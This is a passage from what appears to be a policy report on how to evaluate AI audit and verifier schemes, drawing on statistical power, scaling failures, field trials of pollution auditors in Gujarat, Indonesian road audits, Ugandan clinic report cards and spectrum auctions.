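Even when a small trial correctly finds that a mechanism works, it will probably overestimate the effect. Suppose an audit rule truly cuts the share of AI products with a serious fault by 10 percentage points, and a pilot measures this effect with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 7 points. By the usual test, an estimate is statistically significant only if it is at least about twice the standard error, here about 14 points. The pilot will therefore either miss the effect or overestimate it, and estimates that reach significance will average about 18 points.

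This pilot has a power of 0.3, so a significant result would overstate the true effect by a factor of about 1.8 on average. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) explains how power and overstatement are related. At a power of 0.8, the average overstatement is only 12%. It becomes a problem below a power of about 0.5, and below 0.1 a significant result is quite likely to point in the wrong direction.

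One of their examples is a 2007 study of 2,972 Americans, in which 56% of the first children of the most attractive parents were girls, against 48% for everyone else. The difference was statistically significant. But research on sex ratios at birth usually finds differences of about one point or less, and in this study only a difference above 6.5 points could have been significant. Gelman and Carlin calculated that if the true difference were a full point, a significant result from such a study would overstate its size by a factor of about eight on average and have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction.

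This affects the choice between adopting and waiting. The earlier example put the benefit of a working mechanism at 100 and the value of adopting it at once at 20. If the 100 came from a small pilot that produced an estimate 1.8 times the real benefit, the real benefit would be about 56, and adopting at once would be worth slightly less than doing nothing.

The error can carry over into the next study. Evaluators who believed the 18-point estimate might plan a repeat with a power of 0.8 to detect an effect of that size, but its power to detect the true effect of 10 points would be only about 0.34. Gelman and Carlin therefore recommend taking the assumed effect from outside evidence, never from the study's own result.

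Any correction would be rough because it depends on outside evidence, which AI oversight lacks. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, reports that Gelman now sees Type S and M error calculations mainly as a way to make a point about study design and would not use them in practice. Even without an exact correction factor, the cut-off for significance guarantees some exaggeration whenever power is low.

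### Why real effects shrink at scale

A real, accurately measured effect can also shrink when a government extends a programme. *Will It Scale?* (2024), by the economists Omar Al-Ubaydli and John List in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives five causes of disappointment at scale. The original finding may have been a fluke. The people or conditions in the pilot may have been unusual. The programme may harm people outside it in ways that a small trial can't detect, or cost more per case as it grows. The paper's example of a fluke is D.A.R.E., an American programme that taught schoolchildren to resist drugs. An early study in Honolulu put the chance of a false positive at 2%, and the government expanded the programme, but later studies found that it did not work.

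The best measurement of how much flukes and selective publication matter comes from trials of nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. Governments have set up "nudge units" to test them on real public services. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares 126 randomised trials from two of the largest units in the United States, covering 23 million people, with nudge trials published in academic journals. On average, nudges raised the share of people who did what was encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

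DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of this gap to selective publication in the journals, made worse by low statistical power, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves. Their 2020 working paper, *RCTs to Scale*, reports that the typical group receiving a nudge had 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the government ones. They estimated that academics wrote up and published only about one in ten trials with no significant result. The two units had kept records of every trial whatever the outcome, and 87% of their results had never appeared in any paper.

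The comparison is imperfect because the government nudges were not repeats of the academic ones. Academics more often dealt with people face to face, while the units mostly sent letters and emails and worked under tighter institutional constraints. Some of the academic nudges may really have been better. In a follow-up, *Scaling Nudges* (2025) used 123 trials and several large ones on COVID-19 vaccination to study when such effects carry over to new settings. DellaVigna and Linos point out that a nudge costs almost nothing per extra person, so 1.4 points can still be a good return. The danger was in expecting 8.7 points. When they asked people to predict the units' average result, the median forecast was 4 points, but people who worked on nudges professionally guessed 1.95.

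Honest reporting does not remove the bias that comes from where pilots take place. The American company Opower mails households reports that compare their electricity use with their neighbours'. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) uses results from 111 randomised trials of these reports, involving 8.6 million households and 58 electricity companies. The treatment was nearly identical from site to site, and the paper covers every trial, so neither small samples nor unpublished failures can explain its findings.

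Households cut their electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites and by an average of 1.26% at the next 101. Allcott used detailed data on the 508,000 households at the early sites to predict the later results, allowing for differences in income, housing and heating. The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, depending on the method. For a national programme, an error of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

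The early sites differed from the later ones in several ways. Electricity companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas adopted the programme sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Many companies began with their heaviest users, who had the most to cut, before extending the programme to everyone else. Investor-owned companies tended to wait for proof that the reports worked, and their customers responded less. Allcott does not consider any of this irrational, since it makes sense to start where a programme will do the most good. But it meant that a prediction of the programme's effect elsewhere, based on the early sites, was bound to be too high.

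Other fields have the same problem. In the 1990s, two large trials found that an operation to clear a neck artery was relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. The trials had accepted only experienced surgeons with low death rates. As Allcott recounts, a later study found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, and some patients there might have done better with drugs instead. In the 1980s, evaluators of US job training programmes approached 200 sites, and only 16 agreed to a randomised trial.

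Voluntary AI verification and regulatory sandboxes also attract a selected group of companies. A randomised trial among the volunteers would remove the selection bias described earlier, but its result would hold only for them. The trial would probably overstate what verification achieves among developers that join only because a law requires it. It could also understate the benefit if the volunteers are already so careful that a verifier has little to add. Allcott notes this possibility in general terms, and there is no evidence yet on which effect is larger for AI.

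Randomised trials are still worth running. Allcott also estimated the effect at the early sites without the random comparison group, using changes over time and other companies' records, and those estimates were well off the true figure. Randomised results from other sites predicted a site's savings better than non-randomised data from the site itself.

The organisation that runs a programme can matter as much as where it happens. In 2009 Kenya's government announced it would pay for schools to hire teachers on short contracts, outside the civil service. Earlier trials run by charities in western Kenya and parts of India had found that such teachers raised test scores. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the result would hold when the state was in charge. The researchers randomly assigned 192 state primary schools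 from all eight provinces to three groups of 64. One group got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, another got one through the Ministry of Education on the same terms, and the third got none.

After about 17 months, scores in the charity's group had risen by 0.18 standard deviations relative to schools without a contract teacher, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The effect in the government's group was close to zero.

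This contrast is less secure than it sounds. Before the trial, pupils in the government's group happened to have higher scores than the others, and Bold and colleagues adjusted for this. Without the adjustment, the gains were 0.15 for the charity and 0.12 for the government, and the gap of 0.03 was far from significant. The researchers give good reasons for adjusting, since they had assigned the groups by drawing coloured balls from bags and nobody outside the team had seen the earlier scores. But the study is better evidence that charity-run schemes can work across Kenya than that government-run ones cannot.

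In October 2010, four months after the trial began and a year before the final tests, Kenya's education ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. In the trial, pupils gained most, about 0.4 standard deviations, where teachers earned a higher salary and the school's parent committee was trained to supervise them. Only 16 schools had that combination, so the figure is probably inflated, for the reasons given above. The national scheme did not adopt the combination.

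Growth also changed the politics, because nobody had much reason to fight over a few dozen temporary jobs, but a plan for 18,000 provoked the national teachers' union, which demanded permanent posts at union wages. In September 2011 the government made the teachers permanent. Contract teachers were supposed to work harder because they could lose their jobs, and that incentive weakened once a permanent post seemed likely. Oversight by AI verifiers relies on a similar threat, since Connecticut's commissioner may remove a verifier that performs badly. Removing one of five small firms in a pilot would be fairly easy, but it could be much harder in a national scheme, where verifiers would be an established industry and large developers would need their certificates to do business.

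Harm to outsiders is easy to miss in a small trial. List and colleagues found that a $5 coupon led Uber users in Seattle to take enough extra rides to pay for itself, but when the company offered it to many more people, there were too few drivers. Fares and waiting times rose, and overall demand fell. For AI audits, the scarce resource is likely to be auditors. A pilot can hire the few people who understand frontier models well, but an industry-wide rule would require hiring less expert auditors or paying a great deal more.

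Al-Ubaydli and List recommend building the likely causes of failure into the first test. When List and others opened a preschool near Chicago to test a new curriculum, they hired teachers like those the local district would normally attract, because thousands of schools could not all have exceptional ones. A pilot of AI verifiers could likewise include ordinary auditors and at least one reluctant developer. *The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) models the problem, and *How can experiments play a greater role in public policy?* (Al-Ubaydli, Lee and colleagues, 2020) draws twelve proposals from that model for researchers, funders and officials.

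Al-Ubaydli and List admit that such tests cost more and tend to favour famous institutions. A cheaper pilot under ideal conditions is still worth running when failure is a real possibility. If the best auditors, working with willing developers, cannot find serious problems in a model, there is no need to test whether average auditors can.

### What one or two cases can show

The trials of pollution auditors in Gujarat and community monitors in Uganda, discussed in the next section, had many factories and villages to assign at random. A state with a handful of frontier developers has too few for that, and averages over so few cases are of little use. But even a single case contains many observations of how the mechanism operated, which evaluators can use.

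One approach, which political scientists call process tracing, is to write down every step by which the mechanism is supposed to work and check each one. For an AI verifier the chain might run as follows:

1. The developer hires a competent verifier.
2. The verifier gets enough access to the model and the company's records.
3. It finds the serious problems that exist.
4. The developer fixes them.
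5. The fixes prevent harm that would otherwise have happened.

If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of holding, and the steps are independent, all five hold only about a third of the time. A single pilot can be quite convincing evidence that a scheme does not work as designed, because one case is enough to reveal a failed step. Showing that the scheme works takes evidence for all five steps, and the last is by far the hardest to observe.

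Bold and colleagues did this for the Kenyan schools. The government and the charity did about equally well at first. Of the government's schools, 88% hired a contract teacher at some point, against 86% of the charity's, and teachers went to the right grades in both groups. But the government's schools kept the post filled for 11.6 of 17 months, against 13.0 for the charity's. They also received fewer monitoring visits, and their teachers waited longer for their pay. Late pay was significantly linked to weaker results, but fewer monitoring visits were not. The researchers describe their evidence on causes as tentative. *Scaling Up What Works* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2013), an earlier draft, concluded more firmly that strong effects "are lost in weak public institutions".

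Process tracing works best when evaluators decide beforehand what they would expect to see if the mechanism worked and if it did not. Some evidence is almost certain to appear if the theory is true. For example, if a verifier's report caused a developer to change a model, the developer must have received the report before making the change. Methodologists call a check for this kind of evidence a hoop test. A theory must pass it to remain plausible, but passing proves little, since the report could have come before the change by coincidence. Other evidence may well be missing even if the theory is true, but would be very hard to explain if it were false. An example is an internal message in which an engineer cancels a release because of the verifier's finding. Checking for this kind of evidence is called a smoking-gun test.

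The same arithmetic applies here as for trials. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. Suppose evaluators start out 60% confident that the verifier caused the change.

| Test | Chance of seeing the evidence if the verifier caused the change | Chance if it did not | Confidence if the evidence appears | Confidence if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report arrived before the change | 95% | 50% | 74% | 13% |
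| Message cites the finding as the reason | 40% | 2% | 97% | 48% |

A single document can therefore change an evaluator's confidence as much as a well-designed repeat trial would. But somebody has to estimate the probabilities, and an evaluator who hopes the scheme works will be tempted to treat weak evidence as a smoking gun. Publishing the tests in advance helps, as pre-registration does for trials. Access matters even more, because the messages that would settle the question normally stay inside the company.

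Another method, which economists call synthetic control, builds a comparison case by averaging several imperfect ones. Suppose developer X's products drew 40, 44 and 48 complaints per million users in the three years before it hired a verifier. Developer Y had 30, 34 and 38, and developer Z had 50, 54 and 58. Neither Y nor Z hired a verifier, and their average matches X in all three years. In the fourth year Y has 42 and Z has 62, so we would expect X to have 52 without verification. If it has 45, we estimate that verification reduced complaints by seven per million users. The best-known application compared cigarette sales in California, after the state raised its tobacco tax in 1988, with a weighted average of sales in other states.

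Three years of matching figures would be far too few in practice, because almost any series can be matched for a short time by luck. To check whether the gap after hiring the verifier is also luck, the evaluator repeats the calculation for each unverified company as if it had hired one. If those companies show gaps just as large, the fall of seven is not evidence that the verifier had an effect. With 19 comparison companies, the chance that the verified one would show the largest gap by luck is one in 20, which just meets the usual 5% standard. There are not 19 frontier developers to compare, so the method suits state-level schemes or smaller AI companies better. It fails if the verifier's advice spreads to the comparison companies, or if something else, such as a new model, affects the verified company's figures in the same year.

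Legislators can create a comparison group even for a law that will eventually cover every company, by phasing it in. They draw lots for the order in which companies start, then compare those already under the rule with those still waiting. Medical researchers call this design a stepped wedge. It also answers the objection that a trial denies some people protection, because nobody goes without it permanently. The design is useful even with few companies. If six developers start in two waves of three, there are 20 ways to divide them, so the most striking result possible would occur by chance one time in 20 if the law had no effect. If they start one at a time, there are 720 possible orders, and a clear pattern is much harder to attribute to chance.

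When audits are introduced in stages, companies awaiting their turn may improve early, which makes audits look less effective than they are, or put off improvements until an auditor is due, which makes them look more effective. If the effect of audits grows with time, evaluators also have to avoid comparing late starters with companies that have had audits for years, because those companies would still be improving. These problems are easier to manage than having no unaudited companies left for comparison. The Illinois act starts audits for every covered developer on the same day, so legislators would have to amend it before January 2028 to introduce them in stages.

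## Field trials of auditors and community monitors

Researchers have run large randomised trials on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, road projects in Indonesia and health clinics in Uganda. They changed who checked other people's work or what the checkers stood to gain. Uganda is a rare case where a second team repeated a famous trial ten years later and got a different result.

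### Auditors who worked for the polluters

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its smoke and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factory chose and paid the auditor, as AI developers may do under California's SB 813.

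The court had tried to prevent biased reports by requiring audit teams to requalify every two years, barring audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and letting the regulator strike off auditors who cheated. These safeguards did not work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reported that a plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Visiting a typical textile plant and testing its emissions properly cost roughly 40,000 rupees, which means many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they wrote down. The regulator gave the reports only a token review. Factory owners asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator did not follow up on them, but they lost.

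The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, 233 of them came under a new system and 240 stayed with the old one, as chance decided. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
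- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, arriving unannounced to measure the same pollutants at the same spot. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

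Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system without telling the auditors, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, with 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that range. Auditors also reported some very clean plants as just below the limit, probably because making up a passing reading was cheaper than taking a real one.

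Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the particle readings under the new system still fell in the narrow band, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules than under the old ones. So the improvement did not come from firms that were more honest joining the new scheme.

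About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at the plants and found it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (the standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen waste water will take out of a river, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. Plants whose waste water got no further treatment elsewhere averaged 191, and the legal limit was 30, so a plant with an average reading would still have been at nearly five times the limit.

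The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to face severe penalties after an honest report. When the regulator found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure notice or cut the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was less than 50% over the limit.

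The finding on false reports is very strong for a single trial, since the estimated effect is six times its standard error. The fall in pollution is less certain. With a standard error of 0.10, it is barely statistically significant, and it depends partly on several extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11. They argue against capping because those plants had records of violations and their other readings were also high. This is a good reason to believe the readings, but estimates this close to the significance threshold tend to be too large, as the previous section explained. Almost all of the measured fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not significant.

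The reform also did nothing about plants that filed no audit, which were roughly three in ten each year under both systems. Among plants that filed, the fall in pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that especially dirty plants avoided filing under the old system.

### Which part of the package mattered

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the trial cannot separate the effects of its parts, such as back-checks and random assignment. Duflo and colleagues explain that they had too few plants to test the parts separately. Splitting the treated plants into four groups, one for each part, would have left fewer than 60 in each. By a rough calculation, a single part would then have needed to cut pollution by about 0.31 standard deviations to give a significant result, about 1.5 times the reduction from the whole package.

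They also doubt that the parts would work alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money or share it with the client. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps auditors win business, even with back-checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

Two comparisons give some evidence about individual parts of the reform. Auditors' readings at treated plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group at the start of 2010, the second year, when accuracy pay began. Auditors at plants under the old system became more accurate after a recent back-check at one of their clients, which suggests that the prospect of a check matters in itself. Neither comparison was randomized, though, and anything else that changed for the treated auditors at the start of 2010 could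 also have caused the rise in their readings.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the package costs about $1,300 per plant and yields about $7,300 in benefits, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. At that ratio, a government could reasonably adopt all four parts without knowing which one produced the results. A government that could afford only two would have to guess which two to choose.

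*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the trial's funders, describes a parallel experiment with the state's own inspections. The project hired recently retired staff of the regulator, who roughly doubled inspections from two to four per plant each year. The regulator cited more plants for violations and threatened more with closure, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers suspect that too many steps still separated an inspection from the threat of punishment. They estimated a fall of about 0.1 standard deviations, close to the audit reform's 0.11 with extreme readings capped. The two results are therefore weak evidence that better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

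### From trial to state policy

Gujarat adopted much of the reform. According to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that helped fund the trial, the regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the trial's authors belong, reports that software has assigned auditors to plants at random since March 2015, so neither auditors nor officials can choose. Plants pay a fixed fee, and academic auditors recheck some of the work. Neither organisation's description of the adopted scheme mentions accuracy pay, the part of the reform with the clearest separate evidence in its favour.

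India's national clean-air programme encourages other states to copy the scheme, and the US Environmental Protection Agency cited the trial in guidance on independent verification. But 3ie attributes the adoption partly to unusual local conditions. Gujarat was the only Indian state with court-ordered pollution audits, everyone involved agreed that the old system was failing, and the regulator had members on the study team. The reform might be much harder to introduce in a state whose auditors and industries were content with their arrangement.

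J-PAL reports that plants cut emissions of "air and water pollutants by 28 percent", but the original paper found no significant change in air pollution.

J-PAL's account of follow-up research includes no repeat of the audit trial. The later studies test other tools, including a market in pollution permits in Surat, where participating plants cut particle emissions by 20% to 30%, and public star ratings for factories in the state of Maharashtra. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie gives figures for audit accuracy or pollution levels since the new scheme began. Researchers ran the trial for two years with money they had raised themselves, whereas the regulator runs the new scheme indefinitely and plants pay for it. The Kenyan teacher trial gave some reason to expect that a change of operator can weaken a programme. Duflo and colleagues also warned that the effect could fade, for example if back-checkers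 began to collude with auditors.

Extending the reform to the whole state removed the comparison group, but the rechecks can still show whether auditors report accurately. If the regulator published the difference between audit and recheck results each year, anyone could see whether false reporting was returning.

### Government auditors and village meetings in Indonesia

Inspectors and auditors are expensive, whereas the people harmed by bad work are already there to monitor it. Benjamin Olken compared government audits with community monitoring in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), a randomised trial in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. In some villages, officials learned before construction that government auditors would certainly examine the project, when the usual chance was about 4%. In others, organisers invited residents to the meetings where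 officials accounted for the money, and in some of these villages they also handed out anonymous comment forms.

Olken measured how much money had gone missing without relying on the auditors or the villagers. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated what the roads should have cost, based on materials, labour and prices. These estimates served the same purpose as the back-checks in Gujarat.

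Guaranteed audits cut missing spending by eight percentage points. Village monitoring had little effect on average, and its meetings drew an average of 45 to 65 people in communities of about 2,500. Monitoring did reduce the theft of wages, since workers know when they haven't been paid and have a reason to complain, but it did not stop the theft of materials, because no single villager loses much when the gravel is too thin.

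As a side effect of the audits, village officials gave more project jobs to their relatives, which an auditor checking receipts and materials would not object to. The findings are also of limited use elsewhere because the trial raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%, far more than most governments could afford, and did not test anything in between, such as Gujarat's 20%.

### Report cards for Ugandan clinics

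Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson found much better results from community monitoring in *Power to the People* (2009). Their randomised trial covered 50 rural clinics and about 5,000 households in nine Ugandan districts. In half of the communities, local organisations presented a report card comparing the clinic with others nearby and with national standards, on matters such as drug supply. Over three meetings, villagers and staff drew up a plan for improving the clinic and monitoring it. The organisations returned after six months to review progress.

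A year after the programme began, staff absence was 13 percentage points below the comparison group's 47%. Clinics ran out of drugs less often and treated about 130 more outpatients a month, an increase of roughly a fifth. The programme consisted mainly of meetings, but deaths among children under five were about a third lower than in the comparison group, a reduction that few medical programmes match.

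Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2016), in *Power to the people?*, reanalysed the trial with data from the original researchers and reproduced most of the results almost exactly. Björkman and Svensson had meanwhile found that they had calculated some combined effects with the wrong standard deviation, which made them too large. The combined effect on suggestion boxes, waiting cards and posters, for example, fell from 2.55 standard deviations to 0.68 in the reanalysis. The journal's editors and the researchers agreed to leave the published article unchanged, since the direction and significance of the effects held up.

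Other checks raised doubts about the health results. Children in the treated communities had higher vaccination rates before the programme started, so the programme may not have caused the later difference. In some areas, the local organisation that ran the meetings had already been active before the trial. When Donato and Garcia Mosqueira allowed for this, the effects on child deaths and children's weight became smaller and less significant. They concluded that the programme had clearly changed how clinics behaved, but that its effect on health was less certain. Their analysis was published as *Information Improves Provider Behaviour* (2019).

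The mortality estimate was fragile from the beginning. The trial found 49.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 live births, with a standard error of 26.9, which is significant only at the 10% level. The 95% interval runs from 103 fewer deaths to three more. If the programme really prevented 20 deaths per 1,000, still an excellent result, a trial of this size would reach the 10% level only about one time in five, and the significant estimates would average about 59 fewer deaths, nearly three times the true effect. In the original estimate's favour, the fall in deaths was concentrated among children born in 2004 and 2005, who had the most to gain from better clinics in their first months, and for them it was significant at the 5% level.

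The same team later tested the programme without report cards in other clinics, which is probably why J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda* lists 75 clinics instead of 50. That version had no effect on care or health. In the original communities, which had received the information, the team found that the improvements lasted for years.

### The larger repeat

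In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) tried to copy the 2004 programme as closely as possible on a larger scale. The study divided 376 health centres into four groups of similar size. One group got the full programme, one got report cards and separate planning meetings, one got only joint meetings between villagers and staff, and one got nothing. Their article in the *Journal of Politics* covers the 187 centres that got either the full programme or nothing, with 7,288 households in 16 districts. The researchers put the results for the other 189 centres in an appendix because those results did not change the conclusions.

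The programme closely resembled the first one, with report cards, community meetings averaging 100 people, a written agreement between villagers and staff, and return visits every six months. Survey teams who did not know which centres were in the programme measured the results eight and twenty months after it started.

After twenty months, an index of treatment quality had risen by 0.07 standard deviations and one of patient satisfaction by 0.08. Both effects were statistically significant but very small. For example, patients were 2.3 percentage points more likely to say that someone had clearly explained their diagnosis. Centres were also 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs, and the rise in treatment quality was no longer significant when this item was left out of the index.

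Nothing else improved on average. Villagers did not monitor their clinics more closely, staff did not feel more pressure from them, and people did not visit more often. Children were no healthier and no more likely to survive. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small average gains on most of these measures, but the result on staff pressure is less certain because there were only 187 centres.

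Fewer than 20% of households in the treated villages had heard of the meetings, but low awareness does not explain the difference from the first trial, whose meetings directly reached only about 6% of households. Raffler and colleagues think citizens had little reason to push for better service, since they could not punish bad staff or tell whether poor service was due to the staff or to a shortage of supplies. The effect on treatment quality was nearly twice as large where local government health officials attended the meetings. Those officials can discipline staff, so this fits with the Indonesian audits. But the officials chose which meetings to attend, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

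A third Ugandan trial tested barazas, public meetings at which citizens question local officials. Van Campenhout and Miehe, who worked on it, argue that barazas may be worth far more than they cost, even if their effects are small and uncertain, because they are cheap and affect many people. The same could be true of report cards, but only if a government expects modest gains and does not let the meetings replace inspections.

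### Did the result expire?

Raffler and colleagues suggest that the first programme worked because child health in Uganda was then so poor. About 117 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five in 2004, and by 2014 the figure was 59. To support this explanation, they compared trials of similar programmes in six places:

| Country and start of programme | Under-five deaths per 1,000 births | Did people use clinics more? | Did treatment improve? | Did child deaths fall? |
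|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | Not reported |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | Yes | No |
| India (Uttar Pradesh), 2016 | 78 | Yes | Not reported | No |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | Yes | No | Yes |

Clinic use rose in the three places with the highest mortality and in none of the others, which fits the explanation exactly and would happen by luck only one time in 20. But the six results are not fully independent, because the Indonesian and Tanzanian ones come from a single project. Treatment quality shows no such pattern. Only four of the trials have a result for child deaths, and a perfect match among four would occur by luck one time in six. Raffler and colleagues credit the Indian trial with a fall in child deaths in their introduction but not in their table.

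The researchers looked for the same pattern in their own trial. The first survey had recorded no child deaths in 58% of the areas, and in the other 42% the programme significantly reduced child mortality. This support is weaker than it appears. The researchers surveyed about 40 households per area, so whether they recorded a death was partly luck. They had planned a different comparison, using centres where mortality was similar to that in the first trial, and added other cut-offs later. The finding is also hard to reconcile with their main result, which rules out all but a tiny average reduction in deaths. If deaths fell noticeably in 42% of the areas and the average hardly changed, deaths must have risen in the rest, and it is difficult to see why community meetings would cause that.

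A more direct test is to compare conditions at the clinics in the two trials. The trials' definitions and samples differ somewhat, so only large gaps are informative.

| Measure | First trial, comparison group, 2005 | Second trial, before the programme, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Months with drugs in stock | 50% | 93% |
| Patients examined with some equipment | 41% | 68% |
| Waiting time | 131 minutes | 104 minutes |
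| Staff present at a spot check | 53% | 29% |
| Care from traditional healers or self-treatment | 36% | 32% |

Drug supplies and equipment had improved a great deal, which left the programme less to fix, but staff were absent at least as often as before. Raffler and colleagues think the programme saved lives mainly by bringing people into clinics, and that this stops working once most sick people already go. The last row is the hardest to reconcile with this explanation, because about a third of patients were still treating themselves or visiting healers in 2014, almost the same share as nine years earlier.

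The improvement in child health could explain the second trial's result only if it reduced the meetings' effect more than in proportion to the fall in child deaths. If the meetings always prevented a third of child deaths, the second trial should have found about 20 fewer deaths per 1,000, but it found no reduction.

The first trial's result may have been right at the time but no longer hold, but it is at least as likely that the trial overstated the effect on deaths, as small trials with striking results usually do. The Sierra Leone trial is the best evidence that the result was right but no longer holds, because a different team found fewer deaths in a place where child mortality was very high. Both Ugandan trials found that the programme somewhat improved health workers' performance, and the reanalysis supports this, though the effect was much smaller in the second trial.

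Whichever explanation is right, anyone who copied the programme in the 2010s because of the first trial was likely to be disappointed. By 2020, child mortality in most African countries was much closer to Uganda's 2014 level than to its 2004 level. Raffler and colleagues conclude that external validity depends on time as well as place, and that a programme can become less effective in the same country as conditions improve.

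A government should therefore measure how often its own auditors misreport before it copies a reform. In Gujarat, where auditors misreported 29% of readings, an 80% cut lowered the rate by 23 percentage points. Where auditors misreport 5%, the same proportional cut would lower it by only four points, which might not justify the expense. A few dozen back-checks of existing audits would give a rough idea of which case applies, at a small fraction of the cost of a reform.

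Some findings probably stay valid longer than others. The Gujarat result depends mostly on whether auditors gain from pleasing their clients, and that changes slowly. A result about how well a test finds faults in a particular product can be out of date as soon as the product changes.

A failed repeat is hard to interpret if conditions have changed, because the first result could have been wrong or merely out of date. Researchers can reduce this doubt by including places with good and bad starting conditions in the first trial, saying in advance how they expect the results to differ, and recording the conditions in enough detail for a later team to match them. In Uganda this problem took ten years to arise, but AI models change within months. Connecticut's evaluators could prepare by recording how many serious problems each verifier found and how many of those the developer already knew about.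 If a later pilot finds less, other states could then tell whether the verifiers had become worse or the developers had become better at finding problems themselves.

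## Auctions, matching systems and new voting rules in use

The Gujarat audit reform worked mainly by changing auditors' incentives to be honest. Economists call this mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of an exchange, a vote or an inspection so that people pursuing their own interests produce a good result. For example, when two children share a cake, one can cut and the other pick first. The cutter does best by making the halves equal, so nobody has to trust either child.

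Even the rule that one child cuts and the other chooses assumes that the cutter expects the other child to take the bigger piece, and that the two have not made a private deal. Larger mechanisms also assume that people understand the rules and act alone. Decades of use have tested these assumptions in auctions and matching systems, while some newer voting rules have had only a few trials.

### Selling the airwaves

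The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to give radio licences away, at first through hearings at which lawyers argued for their clients and then, in the 1980s, through lotteries for many mobile phone licences. Milgrom (2004), in *Putting Auction Theory to Work*, recounts that thousands of speculators with no plans to run a phone company entered the lotteries and sold the licences they won. An auction should do better, but bidders have a reason to offer less than a licence is worth to them.

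A second-price auction removes the reason to bid less than the true value. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a licence is worth $100 to a firm. If the best rival bid is $60, the firm pays $60 whether it bids $70 or $100, so a low bid saves nothing. If the best rival bid is $80, a bid of $70 loses a licence that would have brought a profit of $20. Bidding above $100 can only add wins at a price above $100, which lose money. The firm's best bid is therefore $100, whatever the others do.

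New Zealand began selling spectrum in 1989 through second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. As McAfee points out in *Auction Design for the Real World*, the rules lacked a reserve price, the minimum a seller will accept. In the best-known cases, a firm that had bid $100,000 paid $6, and one that had bid $7 million paid $5,000. The government also published the bids, so newspaper readers could see how much more the winners had been willing to pay. For a 1990 tender, the New Zealand Gazette's *Radio Frequency Bids and Regulations* lists one lot with a top bid of $500,000 and a next bid of $101,000, and elsewhere valid bids of $2, $1 and $0.

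The theory was right about how to bid but left out what happens when there are few bidders. The damage was also smaller than the anecdotes suggest. *New Zealand Spectrum Policy* (Crandall, 1998) found that the country's mobile phone licences sold for prices very similar to those in the later American auctions, after adjusting for population.

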